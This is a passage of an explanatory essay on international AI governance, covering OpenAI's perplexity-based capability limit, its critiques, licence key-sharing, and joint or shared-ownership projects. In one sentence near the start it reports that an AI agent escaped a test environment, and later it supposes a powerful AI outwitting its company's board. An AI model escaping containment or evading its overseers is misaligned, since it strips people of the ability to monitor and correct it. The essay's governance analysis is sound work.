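On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on capability instead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls on developers to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

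Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Their post does not give a figure for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty.

They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the text has N tokens, and the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of p₁ for the first, p₂ for the second and so on, then

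perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens in a short phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its perplexity is about 2.8, meaning it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss because pretraining is the stage in which a model learns by predicting text. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a collection of OpenAI's own code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). That corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7.

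Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published the company's own results. Loss has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks have become too easy to be useful. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a cap on computing power misses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) includes a reaction in favour of using perplexity rather than computing power for that reason.

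Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees problems with using it as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A limit on loss would also give developers a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

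Loss doesn't fully capture a model's capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could also game the perplexity measure. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so the model has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot this trick but might miss subtler ones. Developers could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when it loosened. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because a flawed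 limit would slow progress and companies could improve it later. They want a third party to judge compliance.

A limit on perplexity would not limit autonomy. Both versions of the dosing product could use the same model, and so have the same perplexity, even though a doctor approves every dose in one and almost none in the other. The limit could allow a mediocre agent to run every hospital in a country while prohibiting a brilliant system that only answers questions. A company could also meet the limit while one executive controlled every copy of the model.

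Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that come closer to measuring autonomy, including how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. For instance, a limit could require people to lead at least half of a company's AI research. Companies would argue about what counts as leading, so an outside evaluator would need to examine samples of the work.

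Any of these limits would have to apply before release, because a limit on released models alone would let a company keep a stronger one for itself. Anthropic's figures included three unreleased models, and 机器之心 reports that the newest scored well above Claude Fable 5.2.

### The power to stop everyone

To enforce a worldwide ban on autonomous systems, someone would need the power to inspect and stop every developer, and that power could itself give a few people control. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

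Aguirre expects much less intrusion, because few companies make the chips and run the largest clusters. That would protect most people's privacy, but the governor could still stop any large AI cluster in the world. A corrupt governor could misuse this power without building any AI, by renewing one developer's licences and letting the others' expire, which would give that developer exclusive access. Whoever captured the governor would gain much more than someone who captured the register for a market of agents.

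Cryptographers can divide the key that signs licences among n holders so that at least k of them must cooperate to use it. Any n − k + 1 holders can then stop the chips by refusing to renew their licences. If five governments hold the key and three must sign, it takes three refusals to stop the world's AI. If all five must sign, any one of them can stop it and demand concessions. If one signature is enough, each government can keep its own chips running even if the others object. A higher threshold for renewal therefore makes it easier to stop a dangerous project, but also makes it easier for a holder to blackmail the others.

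Another protection is to separate inspection from enforcement, as governments do with nuclear material. Aguirre compares his proposed international agency to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors examine nuclear sites and report what they find but cannot close a reactor. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, and each of its five permanent members can veto them. This arrangement has not given the agency's director control over anyone, but it has also failed to stop determined governments from building nuclear weapons. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Four years might be far too long to wait if AI capability were doubling every few months.

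### Three ways to share the power

States could check one another, build the most advanced AI together, or let several projects compete under common rules. Bostrom's open global investment model is a variation on the last option in which people all over the world could own shares in the developers.

| Arrangement | Who would hold a veto | How control could still concentrate |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual verification | Each participating state, which can refuse inspections or withdraw | Governments could obey the limits abroad and use AI against their own citizens |
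| One joint project | Any member or group with enough votes to block a decision | The project would have no strong rival outside it |
| Several projects under common rules | Each government over the projects on its territory, plus any state with a veto in the common body | One project could outrun the rules, or the rule-makers could favour one project |
| Open global investment | The host government, and whoever holds enough voting shares | Rich investors, founders or the host government could dominate |

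Countries can verify each other's compliance without a central governor. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed, which shows how easily either side can end such an arrangement. In an AI treaty, each country could also keep its own signing keys and give the other only the right to read its chips' reports, so that neither could switch off the other's hospitals. But such a treaty would give most governments no role, and it would do nothing about a president who used permitted AI to escape the courts at home.

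Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the possibility that AI research will accelerate so sharply that the first project to build artificial general intelligence becomes a de facto world government. The project's board would decide whom the AI obeyed, and the AI would soon be strong enough to disarm other countries or stop them from catching up. Forethought would rather see a coalition of democratic governments run the project jointly than a company run it, because company boards have never had to govern political power and because the other coalition members could oppose one that became authoritarian.

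The coalition's members would have fixed votes, weighted by size. Forethought rejects one vote per person because a country might soon be able to create digital citizens. If a coalition had two members, with 60 million and 40 million people, the smaller one could get 70 per cent of the votes by adding 100 million digital citizens. One vote per country would give about 100 small states at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States, which would probably refuse to join. Fixed weights avoid both problems but could become very unfair as populations changed.

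Forethought would leave out authoritarian governments, and it doubts that Washington would accept a global democracy. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. It also calculates that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people gains eight orders of magnitude, while including the whole world adds only about one more. This comparison makes it easy to overlook the several billion people who would have no vote. Forethought wants them to receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their countries' sovereignty, but they would have little recourse if an unrivalled project broke those assurances.

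The terms would be temporary, as they were at Intelsat, the international organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes, and important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held. Either the United States or the western European members, who together had about 30 per cent, could therefore block those decisions. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped any member's voting share at 40 per cent. Renegotiation worked because the United States still needed partners to use the system. A government that hosted a superintelligent AI might not need them, and it could seize the data centres regardless of the voting rules. Members could make this harder by each hosting an essential part of the system.

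Forethought says it holds its conclusions weakly and does not argue that a joint project is best overall. The case for a joint project depends on whether a small lead would soon become decisive, as Cotra fears. If it would, several projects would turn into one anyway, and control by shared votes would be better than control by a single chief executive. If developers stay a few months apart, as they have so far, merging them would create the monopoly that the votes were meant to control.

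Allowing several projects under common rules would preserve competition. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI has called for an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development when safety falls behind. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wants voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. A common body could set the limits while national regulators enforced them and courts heard appeals. This division would make it hard for one official to stop every project, but a government could still protect a project it favours by declining to enforce the limits.

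In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes a model in which private companies would develop advanced AI under their host government's rules, and anyone in the world could buy shares in them. This model is closer to how the industry already works than a new intergovernmental project would be, so countries could adopt it quickly. Foreign governments whose citizens owned part of a company would also have less reason to sabotage that company.

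Shares spread income more easily than control. If four billion people each bought $10 of stock in a company worth $1 trillion, together they would own 4 per cent of it. Founders can also keep control through shares with extra votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta. Forethought's concern about private companies applies here too, since a chief executive with very powerful AI might outwit or ignore the board. A stronger version of shared ownership would limit any one investor's votes and require the host government to get court approval before taking over a company or expelling foreign shareholders.

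### What the United States and China have agreed

Any worldwide limit would need the support of the United States and China. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September 2026.

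Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included that agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

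These are political understandings, and neither government has announced a way to verify them. If they agreed to Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ operations, satellite images would not be enough to verify it. American analysts could identify a Chinese site with 100,000 chips from its buildings, cooling equipment and power supply, but they could not tell from the images whether the chips were training one enormous model or answering questions for millions of customers. The two governments would need to exchange lists of large data centres and either admit inspectors or share records from the chips. They would also need to agree on how to count operations and what would happen if one side exceeded the cap.

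The United States could require Nvidia to build in the necessary features, but Chinese companies such as Huawei design their own AI chips, and Beijing would hardly accept an off switch that Washington controlled. Engineers from both countries would have to examine the designs and be satisfied that the chips sent accurate reports and did not respond to secret commands.

Human control of weapons would be harder still to verify. A drone that waits for an officer's approval may look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. Inspectors would need records of who approved each strike and how long that person had to consider it, and armies normally keep such records secret.
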